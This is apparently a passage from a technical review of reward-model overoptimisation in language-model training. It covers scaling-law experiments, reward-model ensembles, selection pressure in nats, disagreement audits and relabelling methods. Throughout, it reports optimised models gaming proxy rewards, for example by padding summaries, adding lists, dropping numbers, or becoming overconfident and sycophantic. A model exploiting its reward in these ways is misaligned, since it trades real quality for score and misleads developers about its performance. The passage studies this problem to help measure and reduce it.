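The bounds in the previous section are too loose to predict how much quality a developer loses by selecting on an ensemble's score. Experiments can measure the loss directly by optimising the score increasingly strongly and tracking quality separately. Usually both rise at first. Then quality stalls or falls while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

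### A reward model in place of people

Tracing that curve takes far more judgements than people can supply. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning with PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

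They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised distribution of responses $\pi$ and the starting one $\pi_0$:

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

$D$ is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Writing $d=\sqrt D$, the gain in gold score over the starting point follows one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

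$$R_{\text{bon}}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to $n=1{,}000$ and tested it up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores.

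They attribute the shape of the curves to two kinds of error. Random noise in the proxy makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, even under light optimisation. The eventual fall in the gold score must have another cause, such as a pattern in the training data that doesn't hold outside it. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

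The design measures how far a learned score drifts from the gold model it was trained to predict, but not how closely the gold model matches human judgement. If the gold model overrates confident answers, a proxy that does the same counts as accurate, and the experiment records the confident answers as an improvement. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. They also warn that the results might not transfer to real settings because reward models' scores are substantially correlated with one another.

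Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion built on Qwen3. For each proxy they took the highest gold score at any $n$ up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data. More data therefore raises the peak slowly, as going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6. A developer couldn't find the peak this way, because doing so requires the gold score. They optimised only against single proxies, so the ensemble results below still rest on older and smaller models.

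### Copies that differ only in their seed

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design to compare the mean, the minimum and the penalised mean. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the language model 1.4 billion, and the proxies in the main experiments 44 million. The five proxies differed only in the initial values of the output layer and the order of the examples, both set by the random seed. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers flipped 25 percent of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

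With clean labels, best-of-n selection by the mean, the minimum or the penalised mean reached a final gold score about 30 percent higher than single proxies did on average, and none of the three rules overoptimised. With flipped labels, the advantage was about 75 percent, but only the mean overoptimised.

These percentages compare gold scores at $n=12{,}500$, where overoptimisation has had the most opportunity to lower the gold scores of responses selected by a single proxy. They provide little evidence about the gain at the 10 to 30 responses per prompt usual in rejection sampling.

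PPO was harder to control. Without a penalty on KL divergence, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. A small penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without notably lowering the gold score. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2 and lost a good deal of performance. The spread of the five scores helps explain the difference. With clean labels, the spread almost tripled while PPO optimised the mean, which suggests that the language model was finding responses that some of the copies overrated. With flipped labels, it grew about 2.5 times when PPO optimised the mean, but only 20 percent when PPO optimised the penalised mean.

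Increasing the ensemble from four reward models to five helped little. The cautious rules for combining their scores still helped when each reward model had 1.3 billion parameters, about as many as the language model.

Flipping labels at random is an easy test for an ensemble, though, because the wrong labels follow no surface cue that all the copies could learn.

### Reward models with separate pretraining

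Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences instead and varied how much the reward models in an ensemble differed. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the pretraining text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. From these they could build ensembles of five models that either shared their pretraining or did not.

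The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually consistent news summaries. For the first two, the researchers limited the prompt offsets with the same kind of penalty as in *ToolRM*, so that scores from different models could be compared.

On held-out preference data, all 25 models were about equally accurate. At the largest size, accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Yet when two of these models each chose the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one only 43 percent of the time if they shared pretraining and 26 percent if they didn't.

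The table shows how often the chosen summary beat one from the supervised starting model. A larger T5 reward model was the judge, and the ensembles used the mean:

| Parameters per reward model | Single model | Five, shared pretraining | Five, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

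Pretraining the members separately more than doubled the benefit of an ensemble at every size. But a single larger model was often a better use of compute. One model of 770 million parameters clearly beat five of 220 million, which together have 1.1 billion. One model of 3 billion did as well as five of 770 million. On the assistant task, the larger model and the ensemble were closer, and five models of 770 million slightly beat one of 3 billion.

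The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it was judging, so it probably shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model, as a judge for the largest reward models. Its judgements also favoured the ensembles over single models, but showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble in best-of-32 on the assistant task. The study did not use human raters to judge the outputs.

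The cautious rules had no general advantage here. With the largest separately pretrained models, the minimum won 88.3 percent of comparisons on Reddit summaries, while the mean won 90.0 percent. The cautious rules were slightly ahead only with smaller models on that task.

Reinforcement learning separated the ensembles more sharply than best-of-n did. Below are the larger T5 model's scores on the assistant task, with reward models of 220 million parameters and the mean as the rule. A lower penalty lets the language model move further from its starting point:

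| KL penalty | Single model | Five, shared pretraining | Five, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Separate pretraining delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Single 3-billion-parameter models were still improving at a penalty of 0.025, where they scored 2.32.

### Failures that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then found five changes in the outputs that no ensemble had stopped. In the preference data for the assistant task, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly half for three of the five members and for the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they had in common with the post. The news summaries, which were rewarded for factual consistency, became shorter and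 contained fewer numbers, presumably because a summary that claims less is less likely to be wrong.

All five were errors that the ensemble members shared, so neither averaging nor penalising disagreement can remove them. The researchers suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but badly for responses far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

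This picture is more pessimistic than that of Coste and colleagues, and the labels are a likely reason. People's preferences contain weak cues that all reward models can learn, such as a slight tendency to prefer longer summaries. A gold model may have such tendencies too, but its score defines quality, so a reward model that learns them is not making an error.

Ramé and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on WARM, their method of merging reward models. On a summarisation task, a language model trained with a merged reward model won 79.4 percent of comparisons with one trained with a single reward model, according to an automatic metric they call a preference oracle. Merging more models, up to ten, raised the quality reached during reinforcement learning and delayed the collapse.

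They argue that merging copes better with wrong labels than averaging scores does, because each training run memorises wrong labels in its own way and merging keeps mainly what the runs share. But that can include a misleading cue that all of them learned. Merging also rules out separate pretraining, which helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. The main plot compares merging with an ensemble of only two models.

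All three ensemble studies combined copies of one architecture trained on one preference dataset, so they don't show what happens when a developer optimises against reward models from different laboratories. Afrin and Shihab's audit is closer to that case, and its four models from three families were equivalent to only about one and a half independent models.

### How hard filtering selects

Filtering a dataset usually applies much less pressure than these experiments did. For best-of-n, the pressure follows from the ranks. Let $u$ be the share of possible responses to a prompt that score below a given one. Before selection $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ candidates has density $nu^{n-1}$, so

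$$D=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Keeping the top share $q$ of a pool multiplies the density of everything kept by $1/q$, which gives $D=\log(1/q)$. The last column below assumes that scores are normally distributed:

| Selection | Pressure in nats | Average score kept, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| Best of 5 | 0.81 | 1.16 |
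| Top 30 percent | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| Best of 8 | 1.20 | 1.42 |
| Best of 32 | 2.50 | 2.07 |
| Best of 12,500 | 8.43 | 3.9 |

Keeping the top 30 percent matches best-of-8 in KL divergence but only best-of-5 in average score. The gap is far wider between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which uses much more KL divergence for the same improvement. Some of Coste and colleagues' PPO runs passed 150 nats. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against comparing methods by KL divergence. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. The rise in average score from selection is thus a better guide than KL divergence to whether a result carries over.

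Pooled selection also changes the mix of prompts. The 1.20 nats are the sum of that change and the average change in the responses to each prompt. All the experiments in this section compared responses to the same prompt, so they have no bearing on the change in the mix of prompts.

Selection pressure this low is unlikely to make quality collapse if the reward model is reasonable. If the gold score for some proxy peaked at best-of-1,000, which is 5.9 nats, then by Gao and colleagues' formula a selection of 1.20 nats would achieve 70 percent of the maximum gain while still well short of the peak.

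A more consistent problem is that some of the apparent gain isn't real. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this with 3-billion-parameter models on Reddit summaries. Choosing the better of 2 summaries raised the average score by 0.64 points on the reward model used to choose, but by only 0.49 on reward models with separate pretraining. Choosing the best of 64 raised it by 2.21 and 1.68 points respectively. About a quarter of the gain disappeared in both cases, and the true loss may be larger because the other models were trained on the same preferences. An ensemble can recover part of the loss, but a developer who filters lightly shouldn't expect the large improvements that Coste and colleagues measured at $n=12{,}500$.

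Filtering also can't create new responses. If 8 percent of the candidates are lists, keeping the top 30 percent can raise their share to 27 percent at most, even if the reward model scores every list above everything else. In that worst case, best-of-4 would raise it to 28 percent and best-of-32 to 93 percent. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because the language model keeps generating new responses from what it has already learned.

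Preference training lies in between, because the pairs are fixed but the language model can move a long way from its starting point while it learns from them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, also overoptimise. Win rates judged by GPT-4 followed the same formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse. Training therefore adds optimisation pressure beyond that used to select the pairs.

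### Repeated rounds

Some developers filter responses, train on the ones they kept, sample new responses from the trained model and filter again. Suppose that each round keeps the top 30 percent of responses to every prompt, that the same reward model does the scoring, and that training reproduces the kept responses perfectly. After two rounds, the language model generates only responses that were originally in the top 9 percent, which corresponds to a pressure of $\log(1/0.09)=2.41$ nats. Each further round adds 1.20 nats. Three rounds apply about as much pressure as best-of-100, and seven apply about as much as best-of-12,500, where Coste and colleagues stopped.

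The maximum possible share of unwanted features also rises. In the example with lists, a second round of filtering could raise their share from 27 percent to 89 percent. Real training is less predictable, because a language model imitates the kept responses imperfectly and may exaggerate their common features. None of the experiments above tested repeated filtering.

The calculation changes if people supply new preferences each round and the developer trains a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues worked this out for reinforcement learning, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that the distances $d$ covered in each round add up. Splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds then raises the final gold score by

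$$\beta d\log k$$

They did not test this prediction and expect it to fail once the rounds become very short. The gain comes entirely from the new labels, so rescoring with the old reward model would not produce it. Even with new labels, the part of the apparent gain due to random noise stays as large as before.

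## Audits of disagreement between reward models

A developer with the budget for a few thousand new human labels could spend it on the responses that reward models score most differently. Whether that is a good choice depends on why the scores differ. Two reward models may disagree because of randomness in training, or because they started from different base models and learned from different data. They may also disagree because people disagree about the response, or because one model rewards length or layout more than the other. Averaging more models reduces disagreement due to chance, but it cannot produce one right score when people want different things from an answer.

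### Chance in training

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with identical settings on the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs, then used them to score the chosen responses in four sections of RewardBench. The median variance of the ten scores was above 3.8 in every section, so the scores for a typical response had a standard deviation of about 2 points. This is a large spread, because under the Bradley-Terry model a response that scores 2 points higher than another should be preferred 88 percent of the time.

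Some of the spread could come from each model adding its own constant to all its scores, which would not affect any comparison between responses. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also measured how much the models differed on the gap between the chosen and the rejected response. This variance was also substantial, so constants can't explain all of the spread, but differences in scale might. If one model separates two responses by 2 points and another separates them by 6, the variance of the gap is 8, yet both models score the same response higher. For labelling, the share of pairs that models order differently is more informative. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's retrained copies ordered fewer than one pair in five differently.

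The ten models also shared one network. The researchers trained one reward model based on Gemma-2B-it, froze its network, and added nine more output layers beside the original. They then trained only these ten layers, each with 2,048 weights. Because all ten scores depend on the same internal state, they can differ in fewer ways than scores from ten separately trained networks.

However, the short training may have exaggerated the spread. The ten layers trained for 2,060 steps at a learning rate that fell from 0.00001 towards zero. With the Adam optimiser, this can change a weight by only about 0.01 in total, which is no more than the usual size of a new layer's random starting weights. Much of the spread may therefore be left over from the random start. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex for a single linear layer, so longer training would have moved the ten layers towards similar solutions.

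Eisenstein and colleagues' T5 models are better evidence of how much chance matters, because even models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed often gave the highest score to different summaries.

### Base model, developer and size

Released reward models differ in many ways at once, so an audit can only estimate how much each difference contributes to their disagreement. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models from the RewardBench leaderboard. The models came from five developers, had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were built on either Gemma 2 or a version of Llama 3. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This produced a ranking of about 128,000 answers for each Llama-based model and about 256,000 for each Gemma-based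 one.

The raw scores had very different scales. Averages ranged from −30.4 for one Skywork model to 16.6 for a Llama-based QRM model, and variances ranged from less than 0.001 for ArmoRM to 12.0 for the same Skywork model. Christian and colleagues therefore compared rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of answer pairs that two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Every pair of models had a positive correlation, but some pairs agreed much more than others.

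Even models from the same developer could rank answers quite differently. Among the answers that GRM-Gemma2-2B scored highest were "love", "wonder" and "hope", while GRM-Llama3.2-3B scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model mostly to fragments of computer code.

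To explain the correlations, the researchers compared the models in each pair in four ways: whether they shared a base model, whether they shared a developer, how close they were in size, and how close they were in RewardBench rank. Each measure predicted the correlations when used alone. When the researchers used all four together, rank accounted for nearly all of the predictive power, and the effects of developer and size were no longer statistically significant. The best regression kept only rank (coefficient 0.69) and base model (0.05), and it explained 80 percent of the variance in the correlations.

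A model's origin may still matter. The three highest-ranked models in the sample were all 27-billion-parameter models based on Gemma 2, and the next three were all 8-billion-parameter models based on Llama 3.1. Models close in rank therefore tended to share a base and size, which makes it hard for a regression to separate the effects of rank, base and size. The ten models form only 45 pairs, and each model appears in nine of them, so the pairs are not independent observations.

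One-word answers are also an unusual test. Most of a vocabulary consists of word fragments, code and foreign words that no assistant would give in answer to this question, so the correlations largely measure how similarly the models rank implausible answers. A developer filtering data needs to know whether the models agree about plausible ones. Malik and colleagues provide more relevant evidence on this, finding that reward models slightly favour responses from language models related to their own base.

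### Differences in human taste

Reward models learn from human judgements, and people often disagree about the same response. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) measures this disagreement in two datasets that keep every annotator's answer. In HelpSteer2-Disagreements, annotators rate each response from 0 to 4. The highest and lowest ratings were at least 2 points apart for 43.5 percent of responses on helpfulness and 42.0 percent on correctness. In MultiPref, annotators compare two responses, and in 45.6 percent of pairs each response had at least one annotator who preferred it overall.

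Random rating errors could explain some of this. Suppose four annotators have the same opinion of a response, but each rates it one point too high a quarter of the time and one point too low another quarter. Their highest and lowest ratings would then differ by at least 2 points for 43 percent of responses.

Slips of this kind explain the rest of the data less well. They would split the ratings into a high and a low group, with an unused rating in between, for only about 5 percent of responses, but the researchers found such splits in the helpfulness ratings for 28.2 percent. In MultiPref, annotators agreed unanimously about harmlessness for 87.1 percent of pairs, so they weren't simply careless, although many of the pairs probably contained nothing harmful to disagree about.

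Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how reward models score responses that divide people. They took 50 prompts with no single right answer and 15 responses to each, and had 25 people rate each response from 1 to 5. They also collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of responses. They compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench.

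The correlation between scores and ratings fell substantially when the researchers kept only responses that people had rated about equally, and also when they kept only those that raters disagreed about most. The same happened with the pairs, where the researchers compared differences in score with differences in rating. Language models prompted to act as judges had the same problem.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models are poorly calibrated in these cases, but part of the fall occurs because the responses vary less in quality. Suppose that true quality and scoring error each have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71. If quality varies only half as much and the errors stay the same size, the correlation drops to 0.45.

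A similar problem affects the contested responses. The average of 25 ratings is less precise when the ratings are far apart, which lowers the correlation with any score. The subsets were also small, with only 15 of the 750 responses in the most contested 2 percent.

The low correlation matters to a developer choosing responses, whatever its cause, because it means the score is a poor guide to which of several good answers people would prefer. Developers probably face this choice often. When one language model answered the same open-ended prompt 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. Similar answers are not always equally good, but best-of-n on such prompts will often choose between answers of nearly equal quality.

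A reward model's output can give some warning that people would disagree about a response. Wang and colleagues replaced the usual output layer with a small diffusion network, which turns random noise into a score. Running it 32 times on the same response, with different noise each time, gives 32 scores. When annotators' helpfulness ratings were within a point of each other, the scores formed more than one cluster for 37.6 percent of responses. This rose to 55.5 percent when the ratings were at least 2 points apart, and to 63.2 percent when they included both low and high ratings. The warning is weak, since multiple clusters were also common when people agreed.

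### Sensitivity to style

Reward models may agree about the content of an answer but give different amounts of credit for its presentation. Suppose that three models add 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 points for every extra 100 words, whether or not the words are useful. An answer that is 200 words longer than its rival then gets 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 extra points for length alone, which raises its mean score by 0.8. The variance of these bonuses is only 0.11, so a penalised mean with $\lambda=0.5$ would subtract about 0.05 points and leave the other 0.75 points of the length bonus in place.

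Disagreement depends on how much the models' sensitivities to style vary, not on the average sensitivity. Several experiments, including Eisenstein and colleagues' runs that produced longer summaries and more lists, suggest that this average is not zero. Christian and colleagues found a subtler bias towards common words. When the prompt asked for the best thing ever, all ten reward models tended to score frequent words higher than rare ones. Eight did so when "greatest" replaced "best" in the prompt, and seven when "worst" did.

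Positive words are more common in English, which could explain part of this bias. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the bias remained statistically significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". It may come from the base models, which learned to predict frequent words in pretraining. If so, reward models trained on entirely different preference data could still share it.

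A developer can try to subtract a known style bias, as ArmoRM's developers did with verbosity. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, warn that this can replace one problem with another. In one experiment, they trained a language model by reinforcement learning with a length penalty. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

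They also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses may fail to distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias or gone too far. This holds for any measure on those responses, including accuracy and win rates, even if the tester knows the responses' true quality.

Suppose, for example, that a reward model gives extra credit for length and for flattery, and that the long answers in the test set are always the flattering ones. Subtracting enough for length cancels both biases, so every test score is correct. But a short, flattering answer still gets extra credit for flattery, and training can lead the language model to write such answers. Lamparth and colleagues found that length and sycophancy are correlated in language models' responses.

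ArmoRM's developers tuned their verbosity correction on a single dataset. That tuning alone can't show which traits the reward model will score highly in responses from a language model trained on its scores. This is less of a problem when filtering existing responses than in reinforcement learning, because the developer can examine every response before training.

### Mistakes in common

The best measurements of how often models make the same mistake come from language-model judges, not reward models that output a score. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine judges labelled about 1,000 items that had reference labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so the nine count as only about two independent judges.

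All nine judges were right on 290 items and wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one item. In the worst case, where the judges all gave the same wrong label to each of the 51 items, a rule that keeps only unanimous labels would keep 341 items, and 15 percent of their labels would be wrong.

Part of this overlap may come from errors in the reference labels, since nine correct judges are all marked wrong when the reference is wrong. But the judges also shared a bias toward the label "contradiction". Wrongly choosing it accounted for just over half of the errors on those 51 items, although it was the correct label for only 16.5 percent of all items.

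An average correlation can also hide where the mistakes occur. Hossain and colleagues distinguish judges that tend to fail together across a whole dataset from judges that fail together on one vulnerable group of examples. For example, judges might make independent errors on 90 percent of examples, each with an error rate of 10 percent, but all be wrong on the remaining 10 percent. Extra judges would help a great deal on the first group and not at all on the second, yet the overall error correlation of 0.47 would suggest that they are of limited use everywhere. If the difficult group were all the legal questions in a dataset, the developer would need a specialist for those questions, because adding general judges would only make the wrong labels look more certain.

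Reward models may not share errors with one another to the same extent as judges do. Judges usually read instructions and answer in words, whereas reward models are trained on preference data to output a number. The effective sizes in Afrin and Shihab's audit of four reward models correspond to error correlations of 0.52 and 0.56. These are higher than the average for the nine judges, but the two studies measured errors differently, so the figures are not directly comparable.

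Christian and colleagues also found a mistake that two reward models shared despite their different base models. GRM-Gemma2-2B and GRM-Llama3.2-3B both ranked words for minority groups among the worst answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. The researchers think this comes from training for harmlessness, because such words appear disproportionately often in unsafe or rejected responses. The two models have the same developer, so they may well have learned the mistake from the same preference data.

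### Using disagreement to drop or relabel examples

The simplest use of disagreement is to drop the least certain labels. Wang and colleagues tested this with sampled scores from their single diffusion model instead of scores from an ensemble. For each pair, they estimated the probability $p$ that the reference-preferred response scores higher, and defined uncertainty as $1-|2p-1|$. This is highest when $p$ is one half, and it doesn't depend on which response the reference label favours. They then removed the most uncertain 30 percent of pairs in RMB, another reward-model benchmark:

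| Pairs | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy on the 70 percent kept |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.8% | 88.1% |
| Harmlessness | 74.0% | 78.5% |

Based on the figures, about 64 percent of the dropped helpfulness labels and 63 percent of the dropped harmlessness labels were correct, so a developer loses some useful data in return for cleaner labels. It is also unclear how much of the benefit depends on using sampled scores. Uncertainty is high when two responses have almost the same average score, so dropping the pairs with the smallest gaps in average score might work nearly as well.

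In this experiment, the spread between the reward models' scores was much more useful for finding doubtful choices than for correcting them. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each candidate's mean score before choosing the winner raised best-of-32 accuracy only from 57.6 to 57.8 percent on a set of tasks with checkable answers.

Developers can also use disagreement to make training more cautious. Banerjee and colleagues trained the small language model GPT-2 with PPO and multiplied the penalty for moving away from the starting model by the variance of the ten scores. A larger reward model scored 5 percent of the resulting language models below the starting model, compared with 29 percent of those trained with ordinary PPO. Average performance was about the same. But the penalty in the ordinary runs had a weight of 1, while the variances on RewardBench were typically around 4. If the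 variances were similar during training, the new method had a much stronger penalty, which alone could explain the lower risk.

Relabelling is more expensive than these methods but brings in new information. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, used disagreement to choose what to relabel. Their reward models were three LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a shared network. The method works as follows:

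1. Train a language model with PPO on the mean of the three scores, and save the responses it produces.
2. Keep the half of the responses with the highest variance between scores.
3. From these, keep the half whose training gradients best match the gradients on a validation set. This is an estimate of how much each example would help the language model.
4. Have GPT-4 rate the remaining quarter from 1 to 5, and convert each rating to the matching quantile of each reward model's own scores.
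5. Train the reward models on the new scores by regression, then train the language model again.

For comparison, they relabelled a random quarter of the responses. A separate reward model with 13 billion parameters then scored the trained language models on two test sets, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness:

| Reward models and test | Random quarter relabelled | Selected quarter relabelled |
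|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, helpfulness | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-7B, helpfulness | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-7B, harmlessness | 0.71 | 0.88 |

These results and Gleave and Irving's finding that disagreement did no better than random choice could both be right, although they seem to conflict. Disagreement may be a poor criterion by itself but still help when a second filter removes the responses that don't matter for training. Sun and colleagues combined disagreement with a second criterion, so the table doesn't show how much disagreement contributed. They report that removing either criterion made the results worse, and that many high-variance responses were of little value for improving the reward models.

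The gain also depended heavily on the settings. The researchers varied the share of responses that each filter kept, and repeated the test with two versions of the gradient calculation. With the 2-billion-parameter reward models, the standard setting of one half for each filter scored 0.77 and 0.73 on helpfulness, rather than 0.83. In both versions, five of the nine combinations scored below random selection's 0.69. The comparison isn't exact, because some of those combinations relabelled more than a quarter of the responses and others fewer. Still, a developer who copied the method could easily see no benefit.

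Selective relabelling also did better than random relabelling on other measures, but by smaller margins. With the 2-billion-parameter reward models, accuracy on the helpfulness test set was 69.3 percent after selective relabelling and 66.4 percent after random relabelling. GPT-4 also preferred the language model from the selective method in most comparisons that were not ties, but this is weaker evidence because GPT-4 had also supplied the new labels.

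The cause of the disagreement should also affect what a developer asks of annotators. If reward models differ because of chance or because one of them lacks knowledge, one careful label or an exact check may be enough. If they differ because people's tastes do, a single label records only one person's opinion, and the developer would need several ratings per response to measure the split.

Developers should also relabel some randomly chosen examples, because relabelling only the responses on which reward models disagree will rarely reveal errors that all the models share.

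## Selecting responses across prompts, checked against human ratings

A reward model can order every pair of responses to the same prompt correctly and still pick out the worst responses in a dataset. Suppose that it scores two responses to each of two prompts, and that people have rated the same four responses:

| Response | Score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt P, first response | 5 | 2 |
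| Prompt P, second response | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt Q, first response | 1 | 4 |
| Prompt Q, second response | 0 | 3 |

Pairwise accuracy is 100 percent, and best-of-2 selects the better response to each prompt. But a developer who ranks all four responses together and keeps the top two gets both responses to P, with an average rating of 1.5. Random choice would average 2.5, and the best two responses average 3.5. The prompt offset causes this poor selection, and lowering both of P's scores by 6 would produce the best possible one.

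Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed Poolwise to measure how well real reward models do at this task. It calculates the average human rating of the responses that pooled selection keeps.

### Six reward models on HelpSteer

The main test uses 378 prompts from HelpSteer with four responses each. One annotator rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4. The study's six main reward models scored all 1,512 responses, and the researchers kept each model's top 30 percent (454 responses).

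These selections had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33. Random selection gave 2.83 and sorting by the ratings themselves gave 3.73, so selecting by score achieved 41 to 56 percent of the possible improvement. The true maximum is probably below 3.73, because sorting by one annotator's ratings also favours responses that happened to get a generous rating.

Even the three models trained only on preference pairs, whose loss does not determine the offset, did much better than chance, at 3.20 to 3.27. The three trained on ratings reached 3.28 to 3.33, but the comparison slightly favours them because two, ArmoRM and the Mistral-based DPA, were trained on HelpSteer ratings.

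The researchers split the remaining gap into two parts. Keeping each reward model's order within every prompt, but using the human ratings to decide how many responses to take from each prompt, would raise the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Also correcting the order within prompts would add only another 0.035 to 0.055 points. In the example with P and Q, the whole 2-point gap comes from how the places are divided between prompts.

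Even the most accurate reward models wrongly ordered about a quarter of pairs of responses to the same prompt. The second figure is small despite these mistakes because someone who has the ratings can avoid the prompts where the model's order is bad. A developer without the ratings couldn't recover the whole 0.36 to 0.48 points.

Pairwise accuracy was a reasonable but imperfect guide to which model would select best. Choosing among nine scorers by the rating of their pooled selections on half the prompts, rather than by pairwise accuracy, raised the rating of the selection on the other half by 0.04 points. The gain disappeared when the researchers removed 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating. Such prompts don't count towards pairwise accuracy, but they matter a lot in pooled selection, where a scorer needs to distinguish prompts with four good responses from prompts with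 four bad ones.

### Subtracting each prompt's average score

If arbitrary offsets are the problem, the developer can remove them by subtracting each prompt's average score. In the example, the two responses to each of P and Q then score 0.5 and −0.5, so the developer keeps the better response to each prompt and the average rating rises from 1.5 to 3.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this on HelpSteer. Two small language models wrote twelve extra responses to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the researchers subtracted their average score from the score of every candidate. The order within each prompt stayed the same, but all six selections got worse:

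| Reward model | Rating with raw scores | Share of selection replaced | Rating of responses added | Rating of responses removed | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.27 | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.24 | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 3.20 | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM | 3.33 | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.13 |
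| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.28 | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.15 |
| DPA | 3.31 | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.07 |

The last column is the share replaced multiplied by the difference between the two ratings before it. The added responses were about as good as randomly chosen ones.

Subtracting each prompt's mean score failed because that mean contained useful information. Some HelpSteer prompts had better responses than others, and a prompt's mean score correlated with its mean rating at 0.40 to 0.58, depending on the reward model. Subtracting the mean shifted the selection towards badly answered prompts. The third of prompts with the best responses lost between 29 and 102 of the 454 places, again depending on the model.

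When the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The average therefore seems useful mostly because it reflects how well each response fits its prompt, and much less because it reflects how good the text looks by itself.

A simple model can also partly predict the average score that responses to a prompt will receive. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer 4,000 prompts 32 times each. A linear model given only a numerical representation of the prompt explained 46 to 59 percent of the variation in one reward model's average scores on held-out prompts. It explained only 19 to 34 percent within mathematics prompts, so part of its success came from distinguishing kinds of prompt.

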